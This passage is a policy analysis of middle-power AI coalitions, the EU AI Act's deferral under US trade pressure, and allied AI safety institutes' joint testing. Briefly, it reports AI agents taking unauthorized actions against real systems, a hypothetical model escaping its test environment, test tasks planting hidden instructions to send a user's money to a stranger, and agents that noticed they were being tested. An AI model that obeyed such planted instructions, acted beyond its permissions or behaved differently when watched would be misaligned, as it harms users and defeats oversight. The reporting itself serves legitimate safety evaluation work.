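*Middle power AI agency*, a September 2026 paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, proposes such a coalition, starting with Europe, Japan and South Korea. It accepts that they cannot match the United States or China across the whole AI stack. They would pool the layers that need scale, such as large training runs, computing power, testing and some datasets. Each country and its companies would keep control of the applications built on top.

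The coalition would concentrate on AI for factories, power grids, hospitals, railways and other physical systems, where American companies are less dominant than in general-purpose models. China is already strong there, with 54% of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024, so Brookings advises the coalition to focus on buyers who care who controls the system rather than compete on price. A hospital regulator, for example, may reject a Chinese controller however cheap it is.

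Government purchasing is meant to supply much of the demand. Governments would commit a fixed share of their spending in certain categories for several years and open the resulting contracts to suppliers from other members. Suppose Germany, Japan and South Korea each promise to buy AI maintenance systems for 100 railway depots. A Korean supplier could then compete for 300 depots instead of 100, and the winner could borrow against the signed contracts to pay for development. Early installations would produce operating data, which the supplier needs to improve the product.

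Brookings' figures show why purchasing matters so much to the plan. The dollar amounts use its exchange rate.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Expected capital spending by five US companies, 2026 | Over $700 billion |
| Public money for up to seven EU AI "gigafactories" | Up to €10 billion (about $12 billion) |
| Private money the EU hopes to attract to them | At least €20 billion (about $23 billion) |
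| All purchases by EU public authorities, each year | About €2 trillion (about $2.3 trillion) |

Even if the EU programme raises all of its €30 billion, the five American companies will spend about twenty times as much in one year. But if EU authorities committed 1% of their purchases to coalition suppliers, that would be €20 billion a year, twice the public money for the gigafactories. Most public purchasing has nothing to do with AI, though, and buyers limited to coalition suppliers may pay more or get a worse product. World Trade Organization rules also limit discrimination against foreign suppliers. Brookings suggests relying on security exceptions, but Washington or Beijing could contest their use.

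Brookings gives two European precedents. Airbus had a company responsible for delivery, its own balance sheet and binding orders from airlines. Gaia-X, an attempt to create a shared European cloud, had a standards association, little capital and no single party responsible for a product. It never produced a rival to the American cloud companies. Brookings therefore recommends that a small group start with one funded project, Japan's Noetra, which has investment from 44 companies and organizations to build AI for robots and industry.

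Noetra also shows how dependent the coalition would remain. It plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which are subject to American export rules. It also plans a robotics-oriented model for around fiscal year 2030, but by then the foreign systems it hopes to replace may already be hard to remove.

### What leverage these countries hold

Europe, Japan and South Korea supply the American AI industry with chipmaking equipment, materials and memory, which in theory gives them considerable leverage. If they withheld memory and chipmaking equipment until Washington accepted a safety rule, South Korean and Dutch companies would lose sales immediately. American developers could keep training on the chips they already own, so the effect on them would build slowly as new data centres ran short of chips.

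Washington could respond faster. Brookings expects that even a cooperative middle-power project might lead Washington to put conditions on advanced chips, tighten cloud contracts, threaten semiconductor tariffs or use its security relationships to discourage members. American export rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that other countries make with American technology. A coalition that cut off supplies could expect at least as strong a response, and Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for defence.

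Brookings advises the coalition to make the mutual dependence visible so that both sides show restraint, rather than use its supplies as a threat. That seems sensible, but it limits what the leverage can achieve. The leverage may discourage Washington from cutting allies off, but probably can't force an American company to accept a limit on training. Used against China, the same leverage would mostly reinforce American export controls.

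### Could a third country certify for both?

A January 2026 paper suggests another source of influence. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, studies "technological swing states", middle powers with real technical capacity and ties to both the United States and China. The argument goes as follows:

1. Even a model's developers can't fully explain its behaviour by inspecting its internals.
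2. Regulators therefore rely on procedures such as audits, certificates and disclosure.
3. The United States and China can't credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or promises.
4. A capable third country that both trust can certify systems and mediate, and so gains influence over the rules.

Suppose the United States and China both promised not to release models that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Neither would hand an unreleased model to the other's laboratory, but a Singaporean laboratory could run an agreed test and tell both governments only whether the model passed. This would fill a gap in the draft US–China treaty, which lets each power block inspections on its own territory.

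Tran's three cases support the general idea of middle-power influence better than the specific role of certifier, since none of them involves certifying an American model for China or a Chinese model for the United States. South Korea obtained American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep sending US equipment to their factories in China. It was hedging to protect its own companies, and the arrangement proved fragile when the Trump administration signalled in mid-2025 that it might revoke the waivers. India used its 2023 G20 presidency to put more emphasis on development in AI talks. Singapore comes closest to being a certifier, because industry groups have used its 2019 governance framework as a template.

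All three countries have since signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology, which gives Beijing a reason to doubt their neutrality as inspectors. Both sides might more easily accept a joint team from Singapore, a member of Pax Silica, and Brazil, a member of WAICO. The team would still need excellent security, since a certifier that leaked one model would lose its role. Above all, Washington and Beijing would first have to make a promise worth checking and let the inspectors in, so a third country could make an agreement between them easier to reach but could not replace it.

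### The case against a middle-power strategy

The analyst Anton Leicht thinks AI governance specialists expect far too much of middle powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the critique. The EU's AI Act has run into repeated delays, and enforcing it against frontier developers is politically risky. International agreements can't bind an American government that treats control over domestic AI development as a strategic necessity. Older technology rules could reach foreign companies partly because they attracted little political attention, and AI now attracts a lot.

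Leicht concludes that domestic rules to constrain frontier development were always of little use and are now counterproductive. Countries without a frontier developer suffer AI's disruption but receive few of its gains, and chasing sovereignty could leave them on a "permanent periphery". They would do better to govern how people and companies use AI models.

The funding gap strengthens this critique. Brookings estimates that its proposal would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national sources could provide tens of billions. Cheap Chinese open-weight models also weaken the commercial case for building another general-purpose model. A coalition that built one anyway could end up with an expensive model that its own members didn't want to use.

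But the gap matters much less for testing. Britain's latest budget provides a total of £500 million for testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Many middle powers could afford a testing institute even if they could never afford a frontier model. Leicht's argument is therefore persuasive against plans to constrain training from abroad, but less persuasive against cooperation on evidence and standards.

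### What twenty jurisdictions have legislated

Schwab and colleagues examined laws, guidance, strategies and proposals in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, as they stood on July 30, 2026. They looked for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessment of severe risks, evaluation of models, prohibitions, and reporting of serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had at least one provision in three or more areas, and eleven had at least one in each of the four. Only five had more than one provision in every area.

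Most of the provisions are weak, and only 22% are in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI, because the precise definitions are mostly in guidance and strategies. Prohibitions are almost four times as likely to cover how a system is used as what it can do, so authorities often have to wait for harm before they can act.

Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Several have set up bodies that test models, but almost none of these bodies can act on the results. If such a body found that a model could help attack a power grid, it could warn the government but could not itself keep the model off the market.

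Governments are already doing much of what Leicht recommends, because most of the binding duties they impose fall on businesses that deploy or buy AI. Schwab and colleagues go further and conclude that countries can close many gaps at home before they agree internationally on which capabilities to prohibit. Kenya and Nigeria, for instance, are drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties on providers. But the survey counts legal provisions, so it can't show whether a foreign developer would obey a stricter law or leave the market.

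### Which tasks can go ahead

Gathering evidence depends least on the two governments. The UN panel can review published research, and any competent institute can download an open-weight Chinese model and test it without permission. Closed American models are harder to test thoroughly because the company has to cooperate. Such tests can produce important findings. In July 2026, according to Schwab and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute reported nineteen incidents in ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unauthorized action against real systems or people.

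Middle powers can also agree on standards by themselves. If Japan, Brazil and the EU used the same risk classes and test report format, a company could document its product once for all three. As with WAICO's guidelines, foreign companies would adopt the format more readily if public contracts required it. The size of the combined market matters more than the number of countries.

A country can also set rules for its own market without the two powers, and these work in the looser sense of changing what reaches users. Researchers disagree about whether they change what developers build. Schwab and colleagues cite one argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and just supply more paperwork in Europe. Another researcher argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so making separate versions for each market would be too expensive. Sales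 rules also do little about open-weight models that people download directly.

Incident sharing gives governments only some of the information they need. If criminals use an AI system to attack hospitals in Brazil, the Brazilian government can warn South Korea about the method but may not know which model the criminals used. The maker of a closed model may be able to find and block the accounts involved, but usually only that company has the records. Failures inside a company, such as a model escaping its test environment, will stay hidden unless the company discloses them or its own government requires it to.

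Limits on AI training can't go ahead without the United States and China, because the other countries have too little of the world's computing power and can't inspect American or Chinese data centres without permission. They could still draft a treaty and agree on how to verify it, which would save time if the two governments ever wanted one.

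## The European Union's AI rules under US trade pressure

Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues surveyed, only the EU legally requires AI developers to evaluate their models, under its AI Act. In July 2026 it postponed part of the Act, after a year of American threats against European digital rules. Most of the evidence points to causes other than those threats, although the timing makes the delay look like a concession. The technical standards were late, and many European companies and governments wanted lighter rules. Washington pressed hardest on a different law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets competition rules for the largest online platforms.

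### The tariff deal and the threats that followed

Trump and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive), reached a trade deal at Turnberry, Scotland, in July 2025. The Commission published the official text on August 21 as the *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025). The United States promised to cap total tariffs on most European goods at 15%, except where the ordinary customs duty alone was higher. The EU would drop its tariffs on American industrial goods. It also intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt security rules in line with American ones to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern".

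The two sides committed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which would make online services pay telecom companies for the traffic they generate. The statement does not mention the AI Act or the DMA. In it, the EU also promised to address American concerns about four other European measures, which cover deforestation, carbon charges at the border, companies' sustainability reporting, and their supply chains. The EU may have made a private promise on AI, but negotiators were willing to put concessions on other laws in writing.

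The truce on digital rules was short. On September 5, after the EU fined Google $3.5 billion over its advertising business, Trump threatened a Section 301 investigation, The Washington Times (2025) reported. In December, the US Trade Representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists SAP, DHL and the French AI developer Mistral among the companies the office named.

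On February 18, 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed a cable ordering American diplomats to lobby against foreign limits on how US technology companies handle people's data. Reuters saw the cable, and CP24 (2026) carried its report. heise online's *US Government Intensifies Fight Against Data Sovereignty Initiatives* reports that diplomats were to "counter unnecessarily burdensome regulations such as data localization requirements", which make companies keep data inside a country. According to the cable, such laws would limit AI and cloud services. For example, a hospital that has to keep patient records in Europe can't send them to a model that runs only in Virginia. The AI Act mostly regulates how AI systems behave rather than where data is stored, so the cable was not a request to delay it.

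The EU had been slow to carry out its side of the tariff deal, partly because of Trump's threats over Greenland. Trump gave it until July 4 and threatened "much higher" tariffs (South China Morning Post, *EU bows to Trump pressure on tariffs but warns of future chaos*, 2026). The European Parliament approved the deal by 440 votes to 151 (Stan, *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*, 2026), and member states gave final approval on June 25 (The Straits Times, *EU-US trade deal to take effect before Trump deadline*, 2026).

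On July 22 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and BusinessEurope (2026) welcomed the "greater predictability" the agreement provided. On July 23 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. On July 24, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Trump said the United States would open a formal trade investigation into the EU.

By October, the United States would not lower its tariffs on European steel unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the DMA, according to a Politico report quoted by Penfrat (2026). The Commission had relayed this condition to EU governments but declined to comment publicly.

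The additional tariffs that Washington proposed in November could exceed the 15% cap for the EU that Newsroom America reported. Nilsson (2026), in *USA hotar EU-handeln igen*, expects the rate for some European industries to rise from 15% to 20%. The Commission has told Washington to respect the agreed cap, according to HuffPost Greece's *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ* (2026).

### Are the European rules trade barriers?

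American critics argue that a law can discriminate without naming a country. If it covers only the largest platforms, and most of those are American, then American companies pay most of the compliance costs and fines. Trump has written that digital taxes and market rules "are all designed to harm, or discriminate against, American Technology" and give Chinese companies "a complete pass". ITIF (2026) quotes him in arguing for a broad US investigation of foreign digital rules. In July, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer complained that the EU's fines on Google exceeded 2% of the EU budget, more than many member states contribute (冯, 2026, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*).

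Section 301 covers services as well as goods, so Washington can respond to a digital rule with a tariff on wine or machinery. Yan Guangpu, a trade specialist whom 冯 interviewed, points out that the cost could then fall on European exporters with no connection to technology. Those exporters would have a reason to lobby Brussels for softer digital rules, so the threat gives Washington more leverage than its direct effect on technology companies suggests.

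The Commission replies that it fines companies for what they do. It found that Google ranked its own shopping, hotel and transport services above competitors' and restricted app developers from telling users about cheaper offers elsewhere. European laws also apply to European companies. The amended AI Act, published by Osborne Clarke (2026), covers anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, so Mistral has the same duties as an American developer of a similar model.

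The American complaint is more persuasive about the DMA than about the AI Act. The DMA covers only a few very large companies, though these include ByteDance, the Chinese company that founded TikTok, so Chinese companies aren't entirely exempt. The AI Act's high-risk duties apply to any company that sells software for screening job applicants, and many of those companies are small and European. If a neutral rule is expensive for foreign sellers, that is a reason to negotiate over testing procedures, not evidence of discrimination.

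### What the EU changed and what it kept

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets separate rules for general-purpose models, which include frontier models. Its most detailed rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. Providers of these systems must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and robustness.

The amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), is dated July 8 and mainly postpones the high-risk duties.

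| Part of the AI Act | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| General-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | No change |
| Ban on AI systems for sexual deepfakes and child abuse images | None | December 2026 |

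The 16-month deferral applies only to stand-alone systems. Systems built into products such as toys and medical devices get a 12-month deferral. A system already on the market when the duties begin can generally stay on sale without meeting them unless its design changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore sell the same version for years without complying.

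The Omnibus also simplifies paperwork for medium-sized companies, weakens the duty to train staff about AI, and moves machinery largely out of the AI Act and into its own safety law. But the law firm DLA Piper says it is "not a suspension of the AI Act". The bans, the rules for general-purpose AI and the penalties remain.

Some changes make the law stricter. The Commission's AI Office gains exclusive authority over most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the provider's own corporate group. It can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. Large American developers are among the companies most likely to be affected. They may prefer one regulator to 27, but the change doesn't look like a concession to a US government that objects to European enforcement.

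### How the technical standards are written

The AI Act describes its goals in general terms. A high-risk system must be accurate enough for its purpose, for instance, but the law does not specify how to measure accuracy. Technical standards fill in such details, and the EU produces them in four steps:

1. The Commission sends a formal request to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC.
2. A joint committee of experts, many of them from companies, drafts the text, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it.
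3. The Commission checks the result against the law and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. A company that follows the standard then benefits from a legal presumption that it meets the corresponding duties.

Companies can show compliance in other ways, but they then have to persuade a regulator without an agreed standard. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which the standards bodies missed. Some systems also need approval from an independent testing body, and national governments were late setting up the authorities that designate these testing bodies.

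A company that sells on both sides of the Atlantic may have to test the same product twice. If it sells a hiring tool in Ohio and Germany, the Ohio customer might want a bias test based on American discrimination law, while the German customer needs the documentation and human oversight that the AI Act requires. Some test data can serve both purposes, but the rest of the European work is mostly a fixed cost. If that cost is €200,000, a company with 1,000 European customers pays €200 per customer, while one with 20 pays €10,000. Differing rules are therefore hardest on small companies, including European ones that want to sell in America. Costs rise further if the two sets of rules conflict and the company has to build two versions.

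These costs are probably modest across the whole economy. The Commission estimated that its proposed Omnibus could save businesses and public authorities €297 million to €433 million, about 1% of the $40 billion the EU said it would spend on American chips. That estimate mainly covers administrative costs, so it leaves out any sales companies lose by avoiding the European market.

The European Union and the United States could reduce duplicate testing without agreeing on the same rules. Under mutual recognition, an American laboratory can check a product against European requirements before export. In their 2025 joint statement, the two sides confirmed such an arrangement for radio equipment, promised to negotiate one for cybersecurity, and encouraged their standards bodies to work together. The statement did not include one for AI.

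### Did trade pressure cause the deferral?

| Date | Trade and digital dispute | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | | EU leaders call for simpler rules |
| April 2025 | New US tariffs on almost all partners | Standards bodies miss their deadline |
| July–August 2025 | Turnberry deal and joint statement | Companies ask for a pause; general-purpose rules begin |
| September 2025 | Trump threatens an investigation over a Google fine | Commission asks for evidence on simplification |
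| November 2025 | | Commission proposes the deferral |
| December 2025–February 2026 | Threats to European companies; diplomatic cable; Supreme Court ruling | Parliament and Council consider the proposal |
| May–June 2026 | EU approves the tariff deal | Parliament and Council agree on the deferral and adopt it |

The EU's general push for simpler rules came before the tariffs. *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council press release republished by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), traces it to October 2024, when EU leaders responded to two reports on Europe's weak competitiveness by former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. In November, before Trump took office in January 2025, the leaders called for a "simplification revolution". The Commission has since proposed ten packages of changes, on subjects from farming to defence. But the leaders' call was about regulation generally,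 so it doesn't explain why the Commission later chose to delay the high-risk rules.

Businesses made that request more directly in July 2025, when the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in an open letter. A Commission spokesperson replied that there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed one for the high-risk rules.

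The Turnberry deal and Trump's September threat both fall in that period, which is the best circumstantial evidence that trade pressure mattered. The Financial Times provided some direct evidence in November 2025, when it quoted a senior EU official who said Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the AI Act. Washington therefore had a chance to ask for changes, but the quote doesn't show that the EU made this one in response.

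The European Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), gives different reasons. Consultations had revealed a lack of standards, guidance and designated testing bodies, which could make compliance much more expensive. The Commission had received 513 responses to its call for evidence that autumn and had discussed simplification with member states in June and September. The final law cites delays in the same areas. Governments rarely mention foreign pressure in a legal preamble, so these statements alone don't show whether US pressure influenced the changes. The Commission's reasoning is also harder to check because it did not carry out a full impact assessment, on the grounds that the changes were "technical in nature".

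The original proposal is better evidence because it tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support, as one would expect if late standards were the real problem. Parliament and the Council replaced this with fixed dates to give companies certainty. The duties could now begin before the standards are ready, which would give companies a good argument for another delay.

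The deferral also doesn't fit well with Washington's demands. American threats concerned fines, digital taxes and the DMA. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) quotes Greer saying in April that the two sides were discussing the DMA "really for the first time ever". The EU did not change the timetable for the general-purpose rules, which matter more to leading American AI developers than the high-risk rules do. After the Omnibus became law, Washington announced a new investigation instead of relaxing its threats.

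A concession made purely under threat of tariffs should also have stalled after the Supreme Court's February ruling. The tariff deal fits that pattern fairly well, since the EU approved it only shortly before Trump's deadline, but the Omnibus kept moving. The Omnibus deal, expected in late April, slipped to early May because Parliament and the Council disagreed about products already covered by EU safety laws, according to an analysis on Mondaq. Their real deadline was August 2, when the high-risk duties would have begun.

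This evidence does not fully separate the effects of trade pressure from those of lobbying. American technology companies can lobby Brussels directly and also ask Washington for help, so some American pressure probably reached the Commission as ordinary business feedback. European companies also wanted the delay. Marilena Raouna, Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs, presented the final law as a step towards "a more competitive European Union".

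Without US tariffs, the EU would probably still have postponed the high-risk rules, because the standards were late and its own industry wanted more time. Trade pressure may have made the Commission quicker to give up its July position or more willing to accept a long delay. Internal records of its talks with Washington could show whether American officials asked for the delay and what they offered in return.

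### China, digital sovereignty or Washington?

The EU moved closer to Washington in its formal commitments, approving the tariff deal and joining Pax Silica in the same month. At the chip price used in the draft treaty, the $40 billion it plans to spend on American chips would buy about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, or around 7% of the world's AI computing capacity. That is more money than the EU hopes to raise for its own AI gigafactories. If European buyers follow through, the EU will have more computing power on its soil but depend more on American suppliers. However, the joint statement describes only an intention, and companies rather than the Commission would place many of the orders.

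European politicians have increasingly spoken in favour of digital sovereignty. In June, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries that planned digital taxes (Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). By late November, EU leaders were nonetheless open to such a tax and to a dispute with Trump over it, according to a Politico report summarized in Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026). They have not yet adopted one. Tariffs are one source of distrust, and others are Greenland and the temporary loss of access to Anthropic's models in June.

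There is little sign of a European move towards Chinese AI. The closest thing to one is a dispute over sales to China. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would have Washington threaten allies with export bans if they sell chips or related equipment that could end up in China. The main European target is ASML. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the United States could not dictate terms to the Netherlands, Nilsson reports. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that partners should agree on such controls instead of having them imposed, but that the EU shares the American concern about chips reaching the wrong hands. So the EU and Washington both accept some controls but disagree over who decides on them and how far they should go.

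On November 30, other EU trade ministers backed the Dutch position in principle but thought it too early to discuss retaliation. The Commission must report to the European Parliament by the end of the year on how the tariff deal is working. It will have to explain why the United States has delivered only about three-quarters of the promised relief from its 50% duties on steel and aluminium. If members are dissatisfied, they could vote to restore European tariffs on American industrial goods.

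## Safety institutes and AI summits among allies

In the EU, trade pressure and business lobbying pushed in the same direction, so their effects are hard to separate. The effect of tariffs is easier to separate in allied work on AI safety, because tariffs and US policy on AI changed at different times. A network of government institutes that test AI models has ten members, including the United States. The American institute helped lead the network's first joint test, in 2024, and was absent from the third, in 2025. This timing fits a change in US policy on AI safety much better than it fits the tariffs, and the other members kept testing together while the tariffs were in force.

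### How the network began

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States announced safety institutes at about the same time, and other governments followed. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU, but not China, agreed to link the institutes' work.

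The United States was the first chair of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and hosted its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The other members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The network compares testing methods and publishes guidance, but it can't make rules.

In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* calls this a "re-focus" on long-term priorities. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, place it in a wider trend of removing "safety" from such names. Britain had renamed its own institute the AI Security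 Institute (AISI) in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. The network's new name describes its work fairly well, since its joint tests have always mainly examined how to measure models.

### What the joint tests found

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public tests. They chose easy tests to see whether the three governments would get the same results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the scores.

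| Institute | School maths (% correct) | Reading comprehension (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The three institutes shared their code and found that the gap in maths came from limits on the length of the model's answers and from how the software read them. The gap in reading arose because the American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent time improving its instructions, while the other two used basic ones.

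This matters for any future agreement. A treaty might ban models that score above 80 on some dangerous skill. If scores varied as much as they did in reading, an American inspector would ban a model that British and Singaporean inspectors would allow, even if they all tested it honestly.

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second test, which the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) dates to February 10, 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the multilingual part of the test, which examined whether models follow their safety rules in languages other than English. Singapore put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open-weight models. A third model scored the answers, and human reviewers checked the scores. The automated scores differed from the reviewers' more than 5% of the time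 in six of the ten languages, and 18.9% of the time in Japanese.

The third test, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe the part on fraud and leaks of private information:

1. The institutes prepared 156 tasks and translated them from English into eight other languages. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger.
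2. Two models, one closed and one open-weight, attempted the tasks with simulated tools.
3. Two other models judged whether each agent had acted safely, and human reviewers judged the same records.

The closed model passed 46% of tasks on average and the open one 23%. The best results in the earlier conversational test were around 99%. The two tests used different models and tasks, so the drop is only a rough sign that models which refuse harmful requests in conversation may still carry them out as agents. Not every failure was harmful, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task.

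The judge models' ratings differed from people's in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. One task was to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judge models classified the request as harmless. A government that relied on automated scoring would therefore tend to overestimate how safe agents are.

The differences between languages are much less certain. The institutes ran each combination of model and language only once, and with 156 tasks, chance alone could move a model's pass rate of 40% by about eight points in either direction. Some agents also detected the simulation, which may have changed their behavior.

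The other part of the test measured how well agents could carry out cyberattacks. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models under different settings. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. But the agents ran into faults in the test machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the results may understate the agents' abilities.

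These tests mainly produced knowledge about testing and did not require any developer to change a model. In July 2026, the network turned some of that knowledge into its first guidance document, for outside evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) notes that the guidance builds on an American government publication, so allies still use American work on methods even where American staff no longer take part in the tests.

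### Who controls the testing

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compares what each member did in the three tests. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third test, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring method. The judge models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's reviewers were well placed to spot errors in Kiswahili, but they did not control the scoring.

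Canada has no recorded model runs either, so money is not the whole explanation. Both countries may have chosen their roles, and the published documents may leave out some work. Even so, a government that only translates and labels data can't easily repeat a test when the next model comes out. The network also depends heavily on Britain and Singapore, the only members that led part of each of the three tests. It managed without the United States in 2025, but losing Britain or Singapore would have been much harder.

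### The summits in Paris and New Delhi

At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 governments and organizations, including China, India, Japan, Canada and the EU, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused. US Vice President JD Vance warned there that heavy regulation could kill the industry, and he criticized the focus on safety. Britain, by contrast, objected that the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Critics suspected Britain of following Washington, perhaps to stay on good terms before a trade negotiation, but the British government denied it.

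The declaration in New Delhi a year later had more than 80 signatories, including the United States, Britain, China and the other leading AI powers. It relied on voluntary initiatives and set no limits on developers, so the United States could sign it the same month it rejected global governance of AI.

The content of the two texts and Washington's view of AI regulation explain this pattern better than tariffs do. The United States refused to sign the Paris text before it had put broad tariffs on its allies, and it signed the New Delhi text after ten months of them. The New Delhi signatures are also weak evidence of cooperation, since the text committed governments to very little.

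### The G7's reporting framework

In October 2023, the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. Since early 2025, the OECD has run a reporting framework based on the code. Participating companies answer the same questions about how they find and reduce risks, secure their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Outsiders can use these to compare companies, but the companies choose whether to take part and write their own answers.

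The framework and the leaders' interest in the subject both survived the American tariffs. The tariffs already applied to every G7 member except the United States at the time of the 2025 summit, and *G7 France* calculates that digital topics took up 43% of the words in the leaders' documents from that summit. In May 2026, alongside a ministerial meeting, the G7 updated the framework to draw on more sources of data.

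A few weeks later, at Évian, the leaders' texts left the process out, as Tanner and colleagues observed. The leaders did call for chatbots and other services to be safer for children. According to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), they also told finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models might affect financial stability and jobs, and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models.

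The leaders gave no public reason for the omission. US tariffs on the other members were much the same in May and June, so they can't easily explain why the leaders' texts left out a process that ministers had just updated. It seems more likely that worries about access to American models made a voluntary questionnaire a lower priority. The US government's dislike of international AI rules may also have made the other members less willing to insist on it.

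### What the US institute does now

The American institute has been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump's preferred term for AI. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the institute to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could soften its findings to please the industry, while others hope that being closer to Trump will bring it more money.

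Its leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has filled in since, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

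In June the administration stopped the institute from publishing its assessments of models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked in a letter for publication to resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). NIST lists later items on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so the halt was not complete. But Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, complained in August that the institute's latest reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). In late November the institute released draft guidance for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do without it.

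The United States was still a member of the network in July 2026, and its institute still works directly with the British one. NIST lists a joint exercise by the two institutes between its items on the Chinese models, which suggests that the exercise dates from the summer or early fall of 2026.

### Tariffs or a change in US policy?

| Date | Tariffs on allies | US policy on AI safety | Allied work |
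|---|---|---|---|
| January–February 2025 | Threats, but no broad tariffs yet | Trump revokes President Biden's AI order; institute's staff expect firings | US has only a small role in the second test and refuses the Paris text |
| April–July 2025 | Broad tariffs begin | US institute drops "safety" from its name | Nine members run the third test without the US |
| September–December 2025 | Tariffs continue | US–UK deal backs work between the two institutes | US suspends that deal over trade; Britain becomes network coordinator |
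| February 2026 | Supreme Court ruling; lower stopgap tariff | White House rejects global governance of AI | Network publishes shared testing practices; US signs in New Delhi |
| April–July 2026 | Stopgap, then new duties | US institute loses two directors and stops publishing most assessments | G7 leaders omit the reporting framework; network issues its first guidance |

The American retreat began too early for the tariffs to have caused it. By February 2025, the institute's employees were already bracing for layoffs, as Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025) reported, and the United States had gone from leading one joint test to commenting on part of the next. It imposed tariffs on almost all its partners two months later.

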